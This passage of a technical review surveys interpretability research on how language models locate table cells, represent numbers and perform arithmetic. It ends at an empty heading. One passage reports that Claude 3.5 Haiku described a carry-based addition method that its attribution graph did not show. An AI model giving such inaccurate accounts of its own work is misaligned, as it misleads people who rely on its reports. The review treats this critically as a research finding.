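The attention maps show how models may find cells without reliable counting. Some heads attend to earlier cells in the same column, and others to nearby cells in the same row, especially the row header. Together, these patterns are enough to find the cell where a named row and column meet.

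The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 12,000 retrieval examples with worked reasoning written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy on four other table benchmarks rose by 14.6 points. But accuracy at retrieving cells by row and column number barely improved, from 6.2% to 8.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 9.5% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models may have learned more from GPT-4o's way of reasoning than from practice at locating cells.

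### The same table in a different order

In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answers change when a table's columns are reordered, which leaves its facts unchanged. They kept the header row at the top, shuffled everything else and removed questions that mention order, such as those about the first row. They also searched for the most damaging order. The search represents an ordering as a matrix of fractional weights, uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the correct answer becomes less likely, and rounds the result to a valid ordering.

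The scores below are for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer. TAT-QA consists of questions about financial reports.

| Order of the table | WTQ | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Rows reversed | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Columns reversed | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Random rows and columns | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Worst order found | 0.22 | 0.20 |

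Column order matters more than row order, particularly in the financial tables. Dong and colleagues suggest that moving columns disturbs the token sequence inside every row. The causal rule may also contribute, because reversing the columns usually moves the row labels to the end. A row would then read "121 | 107 | Operating income", and the states at the two numbers can't contain the label. Filings nearly always put labels first, so even the random order is a harsher test than a model's usual input.

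Row order can also carry meaning in accounts. A line called "Other" belongs to the section it sits in, and shuffling the rows destroys that information. This probably explains only a small part of the drop, since reversing the rows lowered performance only slightly.

Dong and colleagues examined the model's attention on one example, a question about which competition had the largest average attendance. After the attack, attention in the middle layers to the cell naming the correct competition fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032, and attention to its attendance figure, 62,202, fell from 0.0082 to 0.0025. They conclude that the new order misdirected retrieval. But after the attack the model also copied out most of the table before answering, so the attention averages before and after cover different kinds of tokens. The response broke off after stating that the maximum was "62", the beginning of the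 correct figure, so the model may have found the evidence but failed to finish the answer.

### Attention compared with human labels

*From Table to Cell* compared models' attention with 1,600 maps in which people verified which cells a question depends on. Attention matched these maps slightly better in models that attend in both directions than in causal ones. LLaDA-8B, a bidirectional model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, had its largest advantage where fewer than a tenth of the cells were relevant, as in most lookups.

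The alignment also depended on row order. Across five shuffles of the rows, the standard deviation of the AUROC (the chance that a relevant cell gets more attention than an irrelevant one) was 0.138 in the causal model Qwen3-8B, 0.074 in LLaDA, and 0.046 in ModernBERT, a much smaller two-way model. ModernBERT was the most stable but had the worst AUROC, 0.569.

The paper uses attention to check a model that works through a table in steps. A plan lists the columns needed for each step, and the check calculates the share of the model's table attention that falls on the cells in those columns. Feedback from this check gave an average accuracy of 81.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for feedback based on word overlap. The gain was 13.0 points on HiTab, but accuracy on TAT-QA fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a difference of a few points on any one of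 them could be due to chance.

The average rose to 88.3% when human relevance maps replaced the plan's cells. Choosing the right cells in the plan therefore matters as much as checking that the model attends to them. *From Table to Cell* describes attention as a proxy for grounding and does not call it a full causal explanation.

### Invented answers

A model can also give an answer that the table doesn't support. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes two internal signs of this. The shortcut score is the share of attention on the few entries that directly link the question to the answer, minus the share on everything else. The grounding score measures how closely the model's state at each answer token resembles its states for the relevant entries.

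On 2,000 WTQ questions, correct answers had lower shortcut scores and higher grounding scores on average, but the practical difference was small. Li and colleagues split the answers into four groups by the two scores, and 80.9% were wrong in the best group, compared with 87.5% in the worst. They counted every answer that didn't match the reference as a hallucination, so these figures include misread cells and bad arithmetic.

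The shortcut score seems to contradict the 200 lookups, because here more attention to the answer cell goes with more errors. This may be because many WTQ questions require counting or comparing several cells, so focusing on one of them can be a mistake. Li and colleagues interpret the grounding score as a measure of the feed-forward layers, but they take it from the residual stream, which also contains the output of the attention heads. Their detector, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, was trained and tested on the same kind of question about a film database, so these figures are weak evidence about tables.

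Kwok and colleagues give a small, clearer example of a model inventing values. They asked GPT-5.4 to write out a table of names and counts in sorted order. It ordered the names correctly but gave every row the value 1, including rows whose values were 2 and 3.

### Headers with several levels

Filings often group columns under shared headers. A quarterly income statement might have "Three months ended June 30" and "Six months ended June 30" at the top, with 2024 and 2023 under each. The header 2024 then appears twice, so matching the year in the question leaves two candidate columns. The model also has to use the upper header, which may be several tokens away from the columns it covers.

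In NEEDLEINATABLE, whether hierarchical tables were harder than flat ones depended on how the question identified the cell. When asked for a cell by row and column number in Markdown, GPT-4o scored 38.5% on flat tables and 10.4% on hierarchical ones. When asked by label, it scored 61.5% on flat tables and 83.6% on hierarchical ones. The labels in the hierarchical tables may be more distinctive, and GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which the researchers filtered by whether it could answer them. In HTML, even DeepSeek-R1 found only 9.6% of cells in hierarchical tables by number. Some of these failures may come from counting columns differently, since a merged header spans several columns and "the 4th column" can be ambiguous.

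### Building rows and columns into attention

Instead of leaving the model to infer rows and columns from delimiters, a developer can supply them. Yen, Lin and Tseng (2026), in *DeepTable*, add two terms to the attention score between table tokens i and j:

score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + α_row · [same row] + α_col · [same column]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training sets separate values of α for every head and layer. Setting α_row = 1 multiplies a same-row token's attention weight, relative to that of an unrelated token, by e ≈ 2.7. The terms don't apply between the question and the table, so they can help a cell's state take in its headers, but they don't direct attention from the question to the cell. A second component adds a vector for the path of headers above and beside each cell, such as "Six months ended June 30" followed by "2024".

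Earlier work on the TableLoRA method tested fixed bonuses for tokens in the same cell, row or column. These lowered accuracy on HiTab from 48.9% to about 41%, which suggests that different heads need bonuses of different sizes.

Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, combining the row and column terms with the header paths improved HiTab accuracy by an average of 7.4 points over TableLoRA. The row and column terms alone improved it by 7.9 points, so adding the header paths did not help on average. The gain from the row and column terms grew with the depth of the column headers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 1.3 points for one header level, 2.5 for two and 6.3 for three.

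The average gain is less certain than it looks. Llama 3 8B's gain of 14.8 points contributes twice as much to it as the other two models' gains combined, and is measured against a baseline published by another team. For the DeepSeek model, Yen and colleagues reran the baseline and got 45.1%. Their method scores 51.2% in the main results but 46.6% in an appendix, both with deterministic decoding, so the gain could be 6.1 points or 1.5.

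The breakdown by question type is more informative for financial use. In the DeepSeek model, accuracy on questions that needed a single cell rose from 53.1% to 61.3%. Accuracy on questions that needed a sum or a division stayed at 0%, because better access to cells such as 121 and 107 doesn't enable a model to calculate 13.1% from them.

TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in numerical tables, separates rows from columns by design. Each layer has one attention step across rows and another across columns, so researchers know in advance which direction a head works in. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the three column heads in each of the model's 18 layers on two synthetic tasks. When the target was a · b + c, ablating one head in the first layer had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any other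 head in any layer. On a task with 50 columns, the head in the same slot mattered most in the seventeenth layer. Another head in the first layer had equally narrow attention, but removing it made almost no difference.

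## How numbers are represented inside the network

A model can copy 121 from a table without encoding how large it is, but it needs internal states that reflect the numbers' size and digits to subtract 107 from 121 or recognise that 121 is larger. Researchers have described these states as positions on a line where larger numbers sit closer together, as separate digits, and as a set of waves called Fourier features. These descriptions overlap a good deal.

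### A compressed number line

On a logarithmic line, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models space numbers this way by putting 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into short sentences and measuring the distances between the models' internal states for them. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with the differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithmic line also fitted better throughout the later half of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. A logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range, which may be why linear probes for a number's value also work fairly well.

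Cacioli points out that any smooth compression would produce similar correlations, so the states needn't contain an actual logarithm. Length might also produce some of the pattern, since larger numbers have more digits. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) checked this with random letter strings in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They projected states onto the direction along which they vary most and measured the spacing between successive powers of ten with an index β, which is 1 for a logarithmic line and 10 for a linear one. For numbers, β was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models. But in Pythia 2.8B it was nearly the same for letter strings (0.53) as for numbers (0.54), and the strings lined up by length almost as neatly. The direction did explain about twice as much of the variation for numbers as for letter strings.

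The result also depends on the projection. When AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the direction that best tracked the numbers' values, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Cacioli tried to separate a number's size from its digit count, and the results give the logarithmic account more support. The logarithm explained 55–63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits explained 8–15%.

### A circle for each digit

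Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the observation that models' errors in addition tend to affect a single digit, which is often not the last one. A model working with approximate sizes should instead miss by small amounts. They trained probes that map a number's state to one point on a circle for each digit d:

circle(d) = (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

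The probes read each digit from its own circle, on which 9 is next to 0. For numbers up to 2,000 that weren't in the training set, they recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe with one large circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time, and probes using most bases other than 10 also did badly. Llama has a single token for 121 while Mistral has one for each digit, so the digit circles don't simply result from how numbers are split into tokens.

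To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved a digit's point to the opposite side, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325. They did this at layer 3 in prompts such as "375 + 0 =", where the model only has to repeat the number. The output was exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and close to it in about half. Editing the number along a linear value direction worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles influence the output, but the low exact-match rate suggests that the model also encodes the number in other ways, or that some information had already moved to other positions before the edit.

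### Waves of different lengths

Fourier features extend the digit circle to other periods. For a period T, the number n becomes the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

and numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a point. For 85 this gives:

| Period T | Remainder of 85 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, so it is odd | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
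| 100 | 85 | 306° | 0.59 | −0.81 |

Suppose the number is 85 and the model can read each angle only to within 10°. At period 100, adding 1 turns the angle by 3.6°, so the last two digits must be between about 82 and 88. At period 10, adding 1 turns it by 36°, so the last digit must be 5 despite the same error. Together, these give 85 as the last two digits. A longer period, such as 1,000, would rule out 185 and 285. The angles at long periods can therefore be imprecise, as long as they narrow the range enough for those at short periods to identify the number.

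This arrangement gives some distant numbers similar representations. If the four periods in the table are weighted equally, the similarity of two numbers n and m is the sum of cos(2π(n − m)/T) over the periods T, with a maximum of 4. The similarity is 3.81 for 85 and 95 but only 1.12 for 85 and 86, so 85 is easier to confuse with 95 than with 86. This agrees with Levy and Geva's observation that most errors were multiples of 10 or 100.

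The Fourier account comes from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They found strong short waves, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, in GPT-2 XL's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch on sums, but 100% when its token embeddings were pretrained and held fixed. Removing long waves inside a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, while removing short ones produced errors below 6.

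### Why different models learn the same waves

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families and found that all had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. The embeddings of other word pieces showed no such agreement.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. The count rises and falls regularly because people write round numbers more often than others. This pattern partly explains the waves in models' embeddings, and a given wave may reflect nothing more.

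Fu and colleagues therefore tested separately whether a linear probe could read n mod T, the remainder after dividing by T. An embedding can contain a wave of period T without making this possible. For example, an embedding could have a single coordinate equal to the last digit plus 100 times the number of tens, so that 85 is at 805, 86 at 806 and 95 at 905. It contains a wave of period 10, but numbers ending in 5 are scattered among the others, and no linear probe can separate them. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but the probe did no better than guessing on the LSTM.

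In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. To find out what teaches a model these remainders, Fu and colleagues trained small transformers on altered text. They scored the probes from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfection:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| No number can attend to another number | 45 |
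| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number drawn at random by its frequency | About 0 |

The waves looked almost the same in all four cases. Models evidently learn a number's last digit from the words and other numbers around it, and how often each number appears isn't enough on its own.

A model can also learn to represent numbers periodically, by their remainders, from training on arithmetic. When each token holds three digits, adding long numbers requires finding a remainder after division by 1,000 at each token, and 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 1,000. Models that Fu and colleagues trained only on such sums learned the remainders for 2, 5 and 10, but models didn't learn them when every number fitted into one token. In base 15, the remainders that could be read from the model were those for 3, 5 and 15, so the periods come from the way people write numbers.

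### One representation or several

The digit and Fourier descriptions overlap. The circle for the last digit is the wave of period 10. The circle for the tens digit puts 85 at 288°, because the digit is 8, while the wave of period 100 puts it at 306°. A probe for one will detect much of the other, and an intervention that flips the last digit also changes the wave of period 10. Between 89 and 90, the tens digit changes, so its circle turns by 36° while the wave turns by only 3.6°. Pairs like this could be used to distinguish the two descriptions.

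The similarity between the wave representations of two numbers depends only on the difference between the numbers, so 1 and 2 would be as far apart as 901 and 902. On a logarithmic line, 1 and 2 are much further apart than 901 and 902. A model could easily have both representations, with the line giving a number's rough size and the waves giving its digits.

Experiments that favoured one description often could not detect another. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards that Cacioli tested, every one except the number 15 is a multiple of ten. Multiples of ten all fall at the same point on waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, so an experiment with these numbers can detect the compressed line but hardly any short waves. Conversely, a probe that must identify the exact number will fail if it can read only the rough size.

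There is causal evidence for all three representations, but which one a model uses seems to depend on the task. Digits and waves affected the outputs when models repeated or added numbers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers. It found that the model's states for two-digit numbers lie on a curve, but that a single straight direction largely controls which number the model picks as the larger.

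The evidence for the logarithmic line is weaker than its geometry suggests. Cacioli shifted Llama's internal states along a direction fitted to the logarithm of size while the model compared quantities. At layer 5, this changed the probability of the model's choice by 2.8 percentage points, four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, it had little more effect than random directions. Later layers may use size in a way that a single direction doesn't capture. The direction is also uncertain, because 26 numbers can't determine a unique direction in 4,096 dimensions.

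### From 99 to 100

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters represent numbers as further apart where the number of digits changes. Neither a smooth line nor regular waves would produce this extra separation. The states for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for neighbouring numbers usually were. Adding a fixed extra distance between numbers on either side of 10, or of 100, improved the logarithmic fit in all the models. Adding it at 15 made the fit worse, and adding it at 150 helped only slightly.

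The improvement in rank correlation was much larger at 100 (0.16 to 0.48) than at 10 (0.02 to 0.09), but the jump itself may not be larger. The numbers around 100 ran only from 70 to 130, and their logarithms differ so little that the smooth line had less to explain. The effect doesn't require extra tokens, since it was strong in Llama 3, which uses one token each for 99 and 100. However, every digit changes between 99 and 100, and the control at 150 doesn't reproduce that. A test at 200 would, because every digit changes between 199 and 200 while the number of digits stays the same.

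In Llama 3 8B, shifting layer 5 activations along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest changed the model's confidence in comparisons about 70 times as much as shifting them along random directions. Numbers with more digits are also larger, so this direction may partly encode size. The jump in representation where numbers gain a digit did not visibly harm simple comparisons, which four of the models answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time. Cacioli did not test whether the jump distorts estimates, for example by making growth from 98 to 102 seem larger than growth from 102 to 106.

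### The same number in different contexts

Filings use digits for amounts, years, note numbers and account codes, and the context affects how a model treats them. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar pairs of numbers were. Logarithmic distance explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance, the number of characters to change, explained 21%. By edit distance, 121 is closer to 721 than to 119. Marking the numbers as integers reduced edit distance's share to 16%, and marking them as text raised it to 31%. Both measures still explained part of the variation in each context.

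Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other properties. In Qwen2.5-Math, most pairs of these tasks used largely separate subspaces, but the numbers kept similar positions relative to each other, and a linear map could usually convert one task's arrangement into another's. The direction that separated odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular to the one for size (88.8°). The study covered only the numbers 1 to 9.

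These shifts make it risky to use a probe in a setting it wasn't trained on. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on equations did not work on ordinary text, although the reverse transfer did work. They did not test table cells, where a number has little text around it, so a probe for financial tables should be trained and checked on tables.

### Decimals, brackets and "in thousands"

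Most of these experiments used whole numbers below 1,000, many of them single tokens. A number that spans several tokens is harder to represent because, under the causal rule, its earlier tokens can't attend to its later ones. In a Qwen model, the state at the first digit of 121 can't encode which digits follow or how many there are, so the model can't assemble the whole value until the last digit.

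In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues read the preceding three-digit group from a number's last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, or nine digits, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A probe at the last token would therefore miss part of a twelve-digit amount, although later attention heads can still read the earlier tokens directly. Fu and colleagues recovered the last three digits of numbers up to 999,999 from the last token in several models. For six-digit numbers in Llama models, this is a weak test because the last token already consists of those three digits.

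A Llama model splits 1,204.5 into 1, a comma, 204, a point and 5. The final 5 is the same token as the whole number 5, so the model has to use the decimal point to interpret it as five tenths. The Fourier formula works for fractions, but a short wave that separates 1,204.5 from 1,204 would need a period such as 1. Tests on whole numbers can't detect such a wave, because every whole number falls at the same point on it. Levy and Geva left fractions to future work. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) probed for the size of numbers in decimal and scientific notation, though the fit dropped to an R² of 0.51 on text from scientific papers.

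Accountants write a loss of 107 as "(107)". The opening bracket comes before the number, so the model's hidden state at 107 can encode that the number is negative, but brackets also surround note numbers and ordinary remarks. On a Fourier circle, −107 has the same cosine as 107 and the opposite sine. The model might represent the loss this way, or it might store 107 and the sign separately. None of these studies tested bracketed negatives.

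A heading such as "in thousands" changes the value of 121 without changing its tokens. On a logarithmic line, the model could account for this by moving every number in the table the same distance. The short waves would have to change completely, because 121,000 ends in 0. It may therefore be easier to keep 121 as it is and bind the unit to it separately. Cacioli's work on durations and distances indirectly supports this. Equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar states than different quantities in the same unit, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance at comparing quantities across units. If this carries over to tables, a model that compares one statement in thousands with another in millions may compare the printed figures, so it is safer to convert them to the same unit first.

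## How models add, subtract, multiply and divide

After a model finds 121 and 107 in the income statement, it still has to subtract them to get 14. In the open models researchers have examined, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token of the prompt, and MLP neurons in the middle and late layers turn them into an answer. Researchers broadly agree on these steps, but they explain in several ways how the neurons produce the answer. Nearly all the evidence comes from problems with whole numbers below 1,000, and most of it from addition.

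### Bringing the numbers together

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) were the first to trace this route, mainly in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They asked it questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at a time with its output from a run with different numbers. At the last token, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from the MLPs around layer 20.

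If patching a component has a large effect, the component could carry either the two numbers or their sum. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues patched between problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching the attention blocks still had a similar effect, so they probably carry the numbers. Patching the MLPs around layer 20 had much less effect than before, as expected if their output represents the answer.

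Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little of this traffic Llama 3 8B needs to solve problems such as 42 + 20 + 15. They restricted the model in three ways:

1. **Layers 0 to 14:** No token receives information about the other numbers. After layer 14, the researchers replace the state at 20 with its average over many problems that have 20 in the same place. The average still reflects a 20 in the middle of an addition problem, but it contains nothing about 42.
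2. **Layers 15 and 16:** The last token can attend to all the others. The other tokens can attend only to themselves and to the marker that opens the prompt.
3. **Layers 17 to 31:** The last token has to finish the calculation without attending to the numbers again.

The restricted model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model had solved. So Llama doesn't need to add 42 and 20 at an earlier token and pass on the result. It can collect all three numbers in two layers and do the rest of the calculation at the last token. Collecting them takes few heads, since accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. Three of the remaining five heads each attend mostly to one number.

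With two numbers, the restricted model kept 85% of the full model's correct answers for addition, 99% for subtraction, 71% for multiplication and 89% for division. The 85% for addition may be due to the bare format "A+B=", because the restricted model kept every correct answer when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is". But the restricted model failed almost completely on short word problems and Python code, where the full model was right more than 99% of the time. To answer a question about a table, a model also has to work out which numbers to use and what to do with them, so it probably relies on communication between tokens in earlier layers too.

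### Many neurons with simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. Their prompts contained only a problem, such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads, with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token and only from layer 16 onwards. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for the circuit to work well.

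Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". For 121 − 107, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 10 to 19, another those of even answers, and a third those of answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Each rule fits several numbers, but only 14 fits all three.

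An automatic procedure matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one type of rule. To check that the rules matter, the researchers set all the neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

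The researchers also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of these neurons doesn't explain the errors. But the neurons raised the right answer's score a little less. For example, a neuron might respond to most even numbers but miss 226, or raise the score of 158 only slightly.

### Adding angles

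In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe addition in terms of the circles on which models represent numbers. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled each number's state with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus one straight direction for size. They call this shape a helix because a circle combined with a straight line makes a spiral.

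In their account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, like adding hours on a clock face. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°. For 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, which is the angle for 5.

A network holds the cosines and sines of the angles, not the angles themselves. To add the angles α and β, it would need something like these identities:

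cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 216° and 324°, the cosine of the sum is (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1, up to rounding, and the sine is 0. These are the coordinates of 5.

In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the helices of the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of their sum, and later MLPs convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked the representation by replacing the state at the first number with their fitted helix. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the real state and 3.1 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms.

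They report that they did not find the model doing the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. They showed that the MLPs receive the two helices and output the helix of the sum, but their explanation of how the MLPs do this is still a hypothesis. Small networks trained to add remainders sometimes use circles in a different algorithm, known as "Pizza", so finding circles doesn't prove that a model adds angles as on a clock. The helix of the sum had less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

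### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models calculate the units, tens and hundreds digits separately. They chose neurons whose activity best distinguished the sums at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then copied the activity of the units neurons from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons control only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573.

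In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap produced exactly the predicted number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were only 15% to 34%. Baeumel and colleagues picked the selection threshold that worked best for each digit, so these figures may be slightly too high. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, a digit circuit included on average about 60% of a layer's neurons.

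Digits affect each other through carries. When the researchers swapped in units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the answer to 347 + 231 moved towards 572 much more than towards 582. The units neurons therefore seem to determine the units digit, 2, without also carrying the 1. But the researchers had selected these neurons using only problems without carries, so they would have missed any neuron that responds mainly to a carry.

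Tokenisation affects how many digits a model has to calculate at once. A Llama model writes 578 as one token, so it has to calculate all three digits together, whereas Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that when Gemma was about to write the hundreds digit, it had a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that soon disappeared, and none for the units. The tens circuit may detect a carry into the hundreds.

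### Rough size and last digit

Baeumel and colleagues compare their results with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). That study used attribution graphs and found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path uses approximate values to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

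This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the answer. An estimate of 101 would lead to 105, which has the right last digit but is off by 10. Levy and Geva often saw this kind of error in Llama 3 8B.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text without an explicit sum. In a list of academic citations, it helped predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The feature was also active in a business table where monthly costs rose in steps of about $9,000, so Haiku seems to reuse some of its addition features when it continues a series of figures.

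When asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure. Haiku probably learned to explain addition from written explanations and learned to add in another way. A model's description of how it reached a figure is therefore not a reliable record of the calculation.

### Twenty-eight neurons in one layer

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. They began with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of period 12 and could in principle answer by moving six steps around that circle.

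The researchers used DAS to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months to add gave the predicted answer in at least 93% of tests. After the MLP, these swaps worked much less often, but the researchers could swap the result. The weekday and hour questions showed the same pattern. In plain addition, swapping the result worked 97% of the time, but swapping a single number before the MLP worked only a little over 60%.

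Patching between tasks gives better evidence of a shared sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February. In 63% of the cases where the model gave the wrong month, patching still revealed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

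To find the neurons responsible, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's output lay in the subspace for the result. Of the roughly 14,000 neurons in layer 18, 28 passed their threshold for addition. They then changed only those neurons, or all the others in the layer, and measured accuracy:

| Change to the MLP in layer 18 | Addition | Months (1 to 12 ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 81.3% |
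| Only the 28 neurons active | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 24.1% | 36.8% |
| The signs of their activations reversed | 3.0% | 14.6% |

Random damage probably doesn't explain these drops, because zeroing all the other neurons in the layer lowered addition accuracy by only 8 points. The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition, but every other layer was working normally in these tests, and the neurons can't add without the attention heads that bring them the numbers and the later layers that produce the answer.

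The neurons fall into six groups, whose activity repeats as the sum increases by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each group also writes to the circle with the same period. The researchers illustrate this with "four hours after 18:00", which requires 18 + 4. The table shows the angles the model needs:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
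| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22 |

Period 20 allows 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and period 50 allows 22 and 72, so 22 is the only number below 100 that fits both. The short periods help separate the answer from nearby numbers. When the researchers turned off just the two neurons of period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

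The neurons in a group compute an angle together. Each one writes in a fixed direction, and their combined output is a vector that points to approximately the right place on the circle. In Llama models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For the hour questions, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depended mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. Multiplying such readings would be a convenient way to form the products in the angle identities, such as cos α cos β, but the study doesn't show that the neurons calculate those identities. For plain addition, both readings depended on both numbers.

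All six periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 have the same position on every circle. This ambiguity showed when the model, after patching from a month question, sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that sums of months are too small for the model to need a hundreds digit. In plain addition, where sums went up to 200, the model must get the hundreds digit another way, perhaps from neurons with longer periods that fell below the threshold. With only the 28 neurons active, most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large.

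The study covers one model and doesn't test subtraction. Steering the model along the circles required enlarging them to ten times their normal size, and even then it failed on some prompts. Later layers therefore seem to use other information too.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

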